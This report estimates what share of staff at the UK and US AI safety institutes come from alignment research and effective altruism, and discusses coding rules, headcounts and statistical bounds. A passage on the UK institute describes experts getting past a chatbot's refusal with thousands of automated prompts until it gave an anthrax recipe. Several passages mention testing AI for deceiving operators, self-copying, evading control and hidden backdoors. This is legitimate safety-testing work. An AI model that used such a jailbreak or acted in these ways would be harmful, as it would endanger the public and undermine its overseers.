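# How many AI safety institute staff come from AI alignment and effective altruism?

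## The institutes and the communities in question

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023, and both looked for specialists outside the civil service. Supporters and critics both say that many of those specialists came from two overlapping communities. One is AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. The other is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Reducing the risks of AI is one of its main causes.

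No government, researcher or journalist seems to have published a full count of staff from AI alignment and effective altruism at either institute, so any figure has to be an estimate from partial records such as leaders' careers, research papers and fellowship lists. Both institutes have changed their names more than once, so "the UK institute" and "the US centre" below refer to each body under all of its names.

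### What the institutes do

The UK institute began as a small team inside the science department. The government created it in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair in June, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September (Markson, *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*). On 2 November 2023, as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park closed, ministers made the team permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute.

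The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the new body three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The evaluations were to cover four areas:

- abilities that could help criminals or weapons-makers
- effects on society, such as biased outputs and manipulation
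- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without permission

Under limits set by the department, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one.

Much of the institute's work is trying to make AI systems misbehave. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times report, describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot for help with making anthrax. When the chatbot declined, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute shares such results with the company that made the system, whose engineers then try to fix the weakness.

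In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained that the new name reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and Kyle said that its work would not change. In July 2026 the government announced that the Cabinet Office would take over responsibility for the institute, according to that department's *Machinery of Government changes*.

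The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards (law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same".

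The centre's latest name follows from Trump's September 2026 directive that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff negotiate voluntary testing agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also assess foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. On 12 October 2026, CNA relayed a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

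Other governments have since set up similar institutes, and the New York Times report lists ones in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Far less public information is available about many of these than about the British and American institutes, and most of the argument about staff backgrounds has concerned those two.

### Alignment research and effective altruism

Alignment research addresses the gap between what developers want from an AI system and what training produces. Developers adjust a system until its outputs score well on examples, tests or human ratings. But a system can score well for the wrong reasons, such as by telling raters what they like to hear, and may then behave differently in situations that training did not cover. Alignment researchers try to detect such failures and design training that avoids them.

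The AI Security Institute lists alignment among seven examples of its research areas. It separately lists "control", which means overseeing systems that are already somewhat misaligned, and "autonomy", which includes a system's ability to evade attempts to control it. These three areas are close to what alignment researchers already do. The other four (cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and societal resilience) call for different training, so people with an alignment background probably cluster in certain teams.

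Some of the early interest in the subject came from outside universities. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and an online community known as the rationalists grew up around him, according to an Agence France-Presse explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. AI companies and academic laboratories now employ alignment researchers as well. For example, Paul Christiano led model alignment work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and is now head of AI safety at the US centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Alignment research ranges from theory to experiments on existing systems, and doing it does not require any particular view on charity or ethics.

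Effective altruism starts instead from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for distant strangers, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to analyse which charities achieve the most. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members give at least a tenth of their income.

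Effective altruists took up AI later, through longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today. In The Standard's explainer, the philosopher Richard Chappell, a proponent of effective altruism, lists the movement's three big causes as global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. He calls the last the most controversial.

Money, careers and friendships connect the two communities. The best-known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which draws on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky was its executive director in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. It also gave about $2.4 million for a project at Mila, a Canadian deep learning research centre. Both figures come from Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the campaigning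 non-profit The Citizens.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, also advertises the institute's vacancies. Its job board page *UK Government, AI Security Institute* showed six open roles. A member of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, shared a call to fill more than 20 positions in *[Linkpost] Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*. Such notices make applications from these circles more likely, but they don't show who got the jobs.

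Despite these connections, belonging to one community does not imply belonging to the other. An effective altruist may spend a career on malaria or battery hens and never read a paper on machine learning. An alignment researcher may study unreliable systems because they pose a scientific or commercial problem, and may think effective altruism is mistaken. Funding is also a poor guide to membership, since a laboratory can accept a grant without its staff sharing the donor's philosophy.

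Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, once shared a home with Karnofsky, who is now married to Amodei's sister and co-founder, Daniela. But Amodei says he is not part of the effective altruism movement. Whether a researcher counts him as a member would therefore depend on whether they go by social ties or by people's own statements.

Writers disagree about what effective altruism is. Byline Times described it as centred on "earning to give", the practice of taking a well-paid job to donate the proceeds. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who went to prison for fraud, gave that as his reason for going into finance. The description is an odd fit for people who pass up technology jobs for a government post, and it leaves out the strand of the movement that matters most here, which encourages people to work on AI risk directly.

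### Why people ask about the share

Two opposing arguments depend on the share of staff who come from these communities. The first is that the communities gave governments an ability to test AI that they would otherwise have lacked. When the British government set up its institute, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and most of that testing took place inside the companies that built them. Ministers wanted their own experts within months. Alignment researchers had already thought about how a system might deceive its operators or resist correction, and some had a motive to take a government job. In explaining why they joined, one safety researcher wrote on the AI Security Institute's website that market forces push AI companies to put speed before caution and that governments have a key role to play.

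The results give this argument some support. According to the New York Times report, the UK institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. It was also the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, attribute that access to the institute's technical expertise. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reports that the US centre is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Christiano as an example.

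Evidence of good work does not show where the people who did it came from. Coleman and Lawrence credit neither community. The New York Times reports that the institute's staff came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Those categories may well include alignment researchers, but they do not identify any.

The rival argument is that these communities have captured the institutes and steered public money towards their own concerns. Byline Times made this case against the British taskforce in October 2023, arguing that a focus on the most advanced systems distracted from the harms AI was already doing, and pointing to members with links to effective altruism. Its evidence varied in quality. For the two researchers it tied to the movement, it listed grants, an advisory role at a funder, career mentoring and, for one of them, public support for the philosophy.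 Byline Times applied the labels itself. Its complaints about two other people concerned ties to Google and the founders of its DeepMind laboratory, not effective altruism. The science department did not reply to its questions.

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* similarly presented Christiano's post at the US institute as part of a wider pattern of influence. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group that studies automated decisions, makes the broader criticism that longtermism and effective altruism receive disproportionate resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

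Critics on the other side of politics fear almost the reverse, that people from these communities obstruct the AI companies rather than serve them. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a campaign of "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025), and officials in Washington pressed such complaints harder in 2026. The two groups of critics cannot both be right about the same staff at the same time, but counting those staff would not settle which group is right.

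The institutes' changing remits offer a rough check on the capture argument. In 2023 the UK institute was to study harms including biased outputs. In 2025 the government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which is the sort of narrowing that Byline Times had feared. But a minister made that change, and he also gave the institute a new team to work with the Home Office on crime, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, which is not a distant or speculative harm. In the United States, two administrations with opposed views on AI safety kept the centre's main duties, which suggests that those duties do not depend much on the philosophy of the people who carry them out.

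Knowing the precise share would not settle the dispute. Suppose 40 of an institute's 100 researchers had come from alignment work. If equally able engineers from AI companies had been next in line for 30 of those posts, the community's real contribution would be ten hires. In a progress report, the UK's AI Safety Institute counted its team's "cumulative years of frontier AI experience", which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. Any engineer with that experience would have added to the total, whether or not they came from the alignment community.

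The capture argument also depends on a person's past shaping their present beliefs, and on those beliefs shaping what governments do. The second link can fail even where the first holds. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the US centre seems to have tested the technology only days before the company took it offline. According to Transformer, the decision to impose the controls came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, and the centre's evaluations had little effect on it.

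## Defining and calculating the share

The share is the number of staff with a background in alignment research or effective altruism, divided by the total number of staff. Both numbers depend on choices about whom to count, and reasonable choices can change the share by tens of percentage points.

### Three coding rules

Three rules cover most of the ways in which writers link people to these communities:

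- The strict count takes in only people who have said publicly that they belong to effective altruism or have done alignment research.
- The employment count adds people who have held a paid post or a full-time fellowship at an organisation on a fixed list.
- The broad count adds anyone with a documented link of any other kind, such as a grant, a course or attendance at an event.

The list of effective altruism employers should contain only organisations that describe themselves as part of the movement. The alignment list should contain organisations, or teams inside larger ones, whose main work is alignment research. Researchers need to settle both lists before they look at any staff, because otherwise they can raise the share by adding an employer after noticing that several staff came from it.

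The strict count relies on people's own descriptions of themselves, so it probably misses many who share the movement's ideas. Some call themselves "EA adjacent" instead. A commenter in *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, on the EA Forum, guesses that many of them mainly fear others will dismiss their views as biased. The collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave people another reason to drop the label. American officials now have a further reason. A White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Khaleej Times. A few people openly declare themselves. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at an AI company, wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identifies as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent".

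The broad count overstates the share because it partly measures how widely one funder spread its money. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023, and that such funding paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and training for young researchers. When one funder pays for so much of a field, many people in it will have some link to that funder.

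The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in a student publication, shows how indirect such links can be. It tied the leaders of one AI standards group to effective altruism through a 2015 forum account, a 2016 conference talk and a director's post at a philanthropy that had received FTX money. It also cited a donation to a political committee, on the grounds that most of the committee's money came from a group whose main funder is Anthropic. The director's post might qualify under the employment count, but the donation is very indirect evidence of what the donor believes.

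The Daily Beast applied a similar rule to a co-author of a government-funded report. It noted that he insisted he was not an effective altruist, then pointed to his years on LessWrong, which it called an EA forum. Campos and Schiff describe LessWrong as the rationalists' shared blog.

The employment count is the best main measure, because outsiders can check a job more easily than a belief, and taking a job requires more commitment than attending a conference. But it counts a bookkeeper who joined an EA charity because she needed work, and misses a devoted volunteer who was never paid. Each broader rule includes everyone counted under the narrower one, so comparing the strict and broad counts shows how much the result depends on the rule.

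### Separate codes for alignment and effective altruism

Some scholars would not separate the AI alignment and effective altruism communities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that they have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its evidence comes from web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) includes researchers in alignment, interpretability (the study of how a system works inside), evaluation, control and governance. It also cites Gebru and Torres's argument that effective altruism is one of seven overlapping ideologies with roots in eugenics.

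A boundary this wide does not work for counting an institute's staff, though it may suit a study of where ideas come from. These institutes test AI systems, so if doing evaluation research counts as membership, most technical staff qualify through their current jobs, and the share comes close to 100% whatever they did before.

Campos and Schiff also use one label for the whole sector, but their history shows divisions within it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000, regarded alignment as an extremely hard technical problem. Around 2015, influence shifted to people from effective altruism who thought the problem was easier to solve and worked more closely with AI companies. The two camps still disagree about whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger or add to it. Campos and Schiff warn that their broad descriptions "inevitably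 oversimplify and mischaracterize many individuals". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Agence France-Presse that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and that global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI.

Coding alignment and effective altruism backgrounds separately also lets anyone report either figure, or a combined one, without going back to the individual careers. The two arguments about the share need different figures, because the claim that these communities supplied scarce skills concerns alignment backgrounds, while the capture claim mostly concerns effective altruism.

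The boundaries of alignment are also unclear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on which research topics belong to AI safety, the wider field that contains alignment. They propose counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice often treat those topics as marginal. A scientist who spent ten years studying biased hiring software would therefore have a safety background under their definition, but no alignment background in the narrower sense.

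Keywords separate safety papers from ethics papers fairly well, but they are much worse at separating the people who write them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to classify 6,442 papers from twelve conferences as safety, ethics or mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, but 51% of authors with at least two papers were, because people move between topics.

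The safety keywords included "red teaming", "jailbreaking" and "interpretability". A security specialist who attacks chatbots could match all three without having worked on alignment. A better test is whether the person's research aimed to make AI systems act as intended. Applying it requires reading a sample of their work, not just the titles.

### Hard cases

Four kinds of career put the rules under strain:

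| Case | Alignment background | EA, strict count | EA, employment count | EA, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantee who rejects the movement | Yes, if the grant paid for alignment research | No | No | Yes |
| Former member who once declared membership | Depends on their research | Yes, marked as past | Yes, marked as past | Yes |
| Safety researcher at an AI company | Yes, if their own work was on alignment | Only if they say so | Only with an earlier post at a listed organisation | Only with a documented link |
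| Academic with one EA-linked grant | Yes, if their research was on alignment | No | No | Yes |

Effective altruists disagree about whether a grantee counts as one of them. *You can just leave EA*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that taking the movement's money "creates a bond" for which the recipient must accept responsibility. That may be right about what grantees owe, but it does not show what they believe. A commenter in *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, another Forum discussion, points out that no authoritative measure of membership exists and compares it to a social identity that people can embrace or reject. On that view, the strict count should exclude a grantee who rejects the identity.

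Whether to count former members of effective altruism depends on what the figure is for. Someone who once declared membership still has that background after leaving. If the question is whether effective altruism brought people into AI safety, former members clearly belong in the total. They are weak evidence of capture, though, since they may have left because they stopped agreeing with the movement. Researchers who record the date of each statement of membership can report the figure with and without former members.

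Other people's descriptions should not substitute for a person's own statement. Khaleej Times reports that Dario Amodei is considered a key figure in the movement's early days, but that would not qualify him for the strict count, whereas an earlier statement of his own would.

The AI company Anthropic does not belong on the list of EA employers because it does not describe itself as part of the movement in the two remarks quoted here. Daniela Amodei, its president, told Wired that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, an EA Forum post that quotes both remarks, disputes the impression they give and points to Karnofsky's job there. Even if the post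 is right about the company's leaders, their friendships and marriages reveal little about an engineer several levels below them.

Anthropic employs alignment researchers, but it also employs people who build products. For companies like this, people coding staff backgrounds need to know which team a person worked in. "Former Anthropic researcher" is not enough to establish an alignment background.

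Academics with a single grant inflate the broad count the most. University researchers apply to many funders, and one award may cover a doctoral student for a year. Whether an academic is coded as alignment depends on what they studied, regardless of who funded it.

Training programmes need a similar cut-off. Campos and Schiff describe both online courses on AI risk and six-month programmes that pair trainees with experienced mentors. A full-time mentored programme can count as an alignment background under the employment rule, but an online course taken over a few evenings counts only under the broad rule.

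### Which staff to count

Alignment researchers are more likely to take technical posts than jobs in finance or communications, so they usually make up a larger share of technical staff than of all staff. Suppose an institute employs 120 people, 60 of them technical, and all 24 of its alignment researchers hold technical posts. They make up 20% of all staff and 40% of technical staff, so supporters and critics could seem to contradict each other even when both quote correct figures.

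The share among technical staff is the better measure of who designs and runs the tests, while the share among all staff better measures who shapes the institute, since people in policy and strategy posts also influence what it does. An analyst could instead weight each person by seniority or role, but would have to justify the weights.

The share can also change over time, because both institutes began small and grew, and later recruits may differ from the first ones. For example, an institute might start with 20 people, 10 of whom have the background. It then hires 90 more, 9 of whom have it, and the 10 founding members with the background leave. The share is then 17% of everyone it has ever hired (19 of 110), but only 9% of current staff (9 of 100). An October 2023 report on the British taskforce may therefore have been accurate at the time but be a poor guide to the staff in 2026.

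Counting everyone ever hired also gives someone who stayed four days the same weight as someone who stayed four years. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of the US centre four days into the job, according to Transformer. He should be counted in a history of the centre's recruitment, but including him would distort a description of the people who do its work unless staff were weighted by months of service.

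Advisers and secondees make it hard to define who counts as staff. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists four officials and a senior adviser, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich. One of the officials, Christiano, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. If he were the only one of the five with an alignment background, the share would be 20% with Reich included and 25% without him. A payroll count can also miss secondees, who may do an institute's daily work while another employer pays them.

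Some people hold two posts, so a count that merges several lists must avoid including them twice. Jade Leung, for example, is the UK institute's chief technology officer and also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, so misclassifying one person would change the US share more than three times as much as the UK share.

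For most purposes, the clearest denominator is the number of employees and full-time secondees in post on a stated date, with part-time advisers left out and technical staff shown separately. The numerator must have the same limits, because counting a well-known adviser with an alignment or effective altruism background in the numerator but not the denominator inflates the share.

### When most careers are unknown

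Neither institute publishes a full staff list, so any count will have gaps. In an invented example, researchers can trace the careers of only 40 of an institute's 100 staff. Of those 40, 14 have an alignment background, 8 have an EA background and 5 have both. Adding 14 and 8 would count those five people twice, so the number with at least one background is 14 + 8 − 5 = 17.

| Background | Staff found | Share of the 40 known | Possible share of all 100 |
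|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 14 | 35% | 14% to 74% |
| EA | 8 | 20% | 8% to 68% |
| Both | 5 | 12.5% | 5% to 65% |
| At least one | 17 | 42.5% | 17% to 77% |

The careers of 60 people are unknown, so the last column gives the range in which the true share must lie. The total is 17 out of 100 if none of them has either background and 77 if all of them do.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) derives such bounds from a basic rule of probability. The overall share equals the share among known cases times the proportion known, plus the share among unknown cases times the proportion unknown. Here that is 0.425 × 0.4 + *x* × 0.6, or 0.17 + 0.6*x*, where *x* is the share among the unknown staff. Because *x* is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, the distance between the bounds always equals the proportion unknown, here 60 percentage points.

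The 42.5% figure holds for the whole institute only if the staff whose backgrounds are unknown resemble those whose backgrounds are known, an assumption that statisticians call "missing at random". Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and it looks especially weak here. Alignment researchers tend to publish papers, post on forums and keep personal websites. The Indian Express describes the UK institute's staff as including weapons inspectors and code breakers, and a code breaker may have spent years in a job that cannot be listed on a public profile. Staff whose careers are easy to trace are therefore more likely to have a background in alignment or effective altruism.

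A filter of this sort can change a result greatly. In Roytburg and Miller's sample of 20,690 authors, 18.3% were mixed, but the share rose to 51% when they dropped everyone with a single paper. Part of the rise is mechanical, since a person with more papers has more chances to match both sets of keywords. Similarly, a coder has more chances to find a link for staff who have written more in public.

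Assuming that the background is no more common among the unknown staff than among the known, *x* is at most 0.425 and the range narrows to between 17% and 42.5%. This assumption is plausible but could be wrong. Staff who want to hide a link to effective altruism might take down their profiles, which would make the background more common among the unknown. Stronger assumptions give more precise answers that people have less reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

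He also describes a way to combine evidence from several groups. Suppose patient records put the chance of survival at 40% to 70% under one doctor, 20% to 60% under another and 50% to 100% under a third. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%, the only range that fits all the records. The method could combine two sources on one institute if both used the same coding rule and covered the same staff on the same date. Combining figures for the British and American institutes this way would require them to have the same share, and there is no reason to think they do.

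Searching the same public profiles again does not narrow the bounds. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, problems of this type improve only with different and better data, such as a data set with fewer missing cases. In the example, each extra career researchers trace narrows the range by one percentage point. If they traced 30 more people and found the background in 6, the bounds would become 23% and 53%. Fellowship records or a staff survey might supply some of the missing careers.

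### Correcting for coding errors

The bounds assume that researchers classified the 40 known careers correctly, which is unlikely. Sensitivity is the share of people with the background whom a coding rule includes, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the rule leaves out. The strict count has high specificity but low sensitivity, while the broad count has high sensitivity but low specificity.

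Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a standard correction from epidemiology. The observed share has two parts: people with the background whom the rule catches, and people without it whom the rule includes by mistake. In symbols, observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share). Rearranging gives:

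true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a rule has a sensitivity of 0.8, so it misses one in five people who have the background. With a specificity of 0.9, the observed 42.5% becomes 0.325 / 0.7, or about 46%. With a specificity of 0.7, it becomes 0.125 / 0.5, or 25%. In the second case, if 10 of the 40 people have the background, the rule includes 8 of them and wrongly includes 9 of the other 30, which gives the observed 17 of 40.

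A modest change in how often coders see a link that isn't there thus cuts the estimate almost in half. This matters most for the broad count, which treats weak links as proof. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword filter on 225 hand-labelled papers. It found 90.67% of the safety papers but also wrongly flagged 41.3% of the papers that were not about safety. If a coding rule for staff had the same error rates, an observed share of 42.5% would correspond to a true share of about 2%. Classifying people is a different task from classifying papers, but the calculation shows that a rule can find nearly every real case and still produce a total that is far too high.

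They dealt with the problem by using a language model to screen the flagged papers, which cut the number from 11,831 to 6,442. Two human coders then checked a sample of the model's decisions. Their agreement with each other was 0.925, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two coders should check a staff count in the same way, though they could agree and still be wrong if, for example, both treated any forum account as proof of membership.

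The formula fails when a rule is as likely to include people without the background as people with it, because the denominator is then zero and the observed share carries no information. Some combinations of sensitivity and specificity also give impossible answers. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.5, the example gives −25%, because a rule that wrongly includes half of the people without the background would flag at least half of the staff, and only 42.5% were flagged. Edwards and colleagues point out that researchers can use such results to rule out combinations that do not fit the data.

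Measuring a rule's accuracy is harder. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* stresses that the correction requires unbiased estimates of accuracy. These normally come from a validation sample, a group whose true status researchers have established by better means. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a larger standard error of 3.7 percentage points, because the validation study had included only 32 women without HIV, too few to estimate the specificity precisely. An estimate of a small EA share would be just as sensitive to error in the rule's specificity.

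For alignment, researchers could check the coding by asking a sample of staff about their past work and comparing the answers with the public record. For effective altruism, it is less clear what the correct answer would be. If membership is an identity that people choose, their own word is the best standard available, and a coder who overrules it is using a different definition rather than correcting an error. Without validation data, researchers should calculate the share using a range of plausible values and report all the results.

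The correction applies only to the 40 known careers, so the other 60 are still unknown. At a specificity of 0.7, about 10 of the 40 have the background, and the bounds for all 100 staff become 10% and 70%. At 0.9, they become about 19% and 79%. Edwards and colleagues also adjusted for women who had refused the test by giving more weight to tested women who resembled them, which moved the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. But just 8% of the women had refused, and the survey had recorded their age, education and other traits. In the invented institute, the careers of 60% of the staff are unknown, and an outsider may not even know their job titles.

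## Official headcounts and unpublished staff lists

The UK institute employs more than 100 technical staff and has not published how many other people it employs. No official total for the US centre seems to be public, but the centre is probably less than a third of the UK institute's size. Any estimate of the share of staff who come from AI alignment and effective altruism therefore relies on rough totals.

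### The UK institute's numbers

According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the science department (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher in frontier AI (the most advanced systems) when Ian Hogarth became chair in June 2023. A minister later told Parliament that the taskforce had 14 researchers. The copy on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, is undated, but the answer probably dates from between September and November 2023, when the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce.

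Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* in February that the institute had "onboarded 23 technical researchers" and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He did not make clear whether the 23 were the whole team or only recent recruits, but they were more likely the whole team. A summary on the AI Security Institute's website describes them as "new" researchers since October, but the team's combined experience rose by only 18 years over roughly the same months. If all 23 had been new, they would have brought less than a year each on average, unless experienced colleagues left at the same time.

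Official figures that include policy and support staff are rarer. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Bhatti (2024) said the institute and the department's AI Policy Directorate had roughly 200 officials combined. Bhatti gave no breakdown, but the directorate had its own teams for regulation, strategy and international work, so the institute must have had well below 200.

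By May 2024 the technical team had grown to more than 30 people, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute gave no staff number in its first-anniversary review that November, so it is unclear whether it met Hogarth's target. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentioned that the team had grown but not by how much.

The next clear figure is in the department's annual accounts, DSIT (2026), where its top civil servant, Emran Mian, wrote that the AI Security Institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff". The institute's About page gives the same figure and lists the policy, operations and strategy teams separately.

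The New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted in May 2026 conflicts with Mian's figure, which covers only technical staff, because it put the whole institute at "roughly 100 employees". Mian's figure appears in accounts for the year to 31 March, so the institute had probably passed 100 technical staff before the newspaper published its report.

The newspaper most likely mistook the technical figure for the total. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* seems to have made a similar mistake in 2024, when it turned "over 30 technical researchers" into "just over 30 London staff". The newspaper and the department may also have counted contractors or secondees differently. If the official figure is right, the total must exceed 100, because that figure excludes the other teams. Nobody has published the exact total, which affects the share of staff who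 come from alignment. For example, 25 alignment researchers would be 25% of 100 people but 17% of 150.

Out-of-date web pages can cause much larger errors. In early 2026, a page on the AI Security Institute's website still had the figure "over 30 technical staff", although its news list ran to 19 February. Dividing 25 alignment researchers by 30 would give a share of 83%.

Even if all 14 researchers from autumn 2023 had stayed, they would make up less than 14% of the technical staff in 2026. If everyone on the May 2024 team had stayed, they would make up roughly a third. Most of the current technical staff therefore joined after the period that the earliest press investigations covered.

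### The US centre's numbers

Outsiders have to estimate the US centre's headcount from comparisons and budgets. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. That would put the centre at no more than 33 people if the UK institute has 100, and at fewer than 50 if it has 150. Transformer did not give the numbers behind its comparison, so any estimate for the centre depends on an uncertain UK total.

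AP and Transformer also compare the two institutes' funding differently. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* calls the US centre "tiny" and puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer gives the UK institute almost six times the centre's funding. The difference seems to arise because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan to the centre's regular $10 million, for a total of about $15 million this year. The UK institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times report, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million.

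The budget puts a rough upper limit on the number of staff. If each employee cost $200,000 a year with overheads (an invented figure), $15 million would pay for 75 people and leave nothing for computing. The real number is probably well below 75, which fits Transformer's comparison.

Staff turnover makes any single figure less useful. In March 2025 virtually all of the institute's staff were on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Federal probation applies to new recruits and to some people who have recently changed agency or become managers. An official memo had suggested that agencies consider firing such employees, which would have nearly emptied the institute, but the mass dismissal did not happen.

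The centre has since lost staff, though AP does not report how many. The director who replaced Collin Burns resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In a body this small, a few departures can change the share sharply. If a centre of 30 people had nine alignment researchers and five of them left, their share would fall from 30% to 16%.

It may also be getting harder to say who works for the centre. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Someone who moved to that office permanently might no longer be counted as centre staff, even while doing much the same work.

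### Years of frontier AI experience

Hogarth judged his early recruitment by his researchers' combined years of work on frontier AI. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, he wrote that the team's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, since the government could not match company pay. A rising total would show that experienced people were joining despite the lower pay.

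| Date | Combined experience of the research team |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | more than 50 years |
| October 2023 | 150 years |
| January 2024 | 168 years |

Hogarth called this his "core KPI", or main performance indicator, in February 2024. His progress report three months later gave a headcount but not the experience figure.

None of these progress reports defines frontier AI experience. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers reported in February, they averaged 7.3 years each. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so the total must include a good deal of earlier machine learning work. It may also include part-time academics and secondees. The Oxford professor Yarin Gal, for example, kept his university post when he became a research director.

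The total also rises without new hires. If 23 researchers stay two more months, together they add nearly four years, more than a fifth of the increase from 150 to 168.

The total also doesn't distinguish alignment research from other work. Hogarth credited one research director, Geoffrey Irving, with eight years in machine learning, including time leading a team that built theorem-proving software and time leading alignment teams. The total would be the same if he had spent all eight years on theorem-proving.

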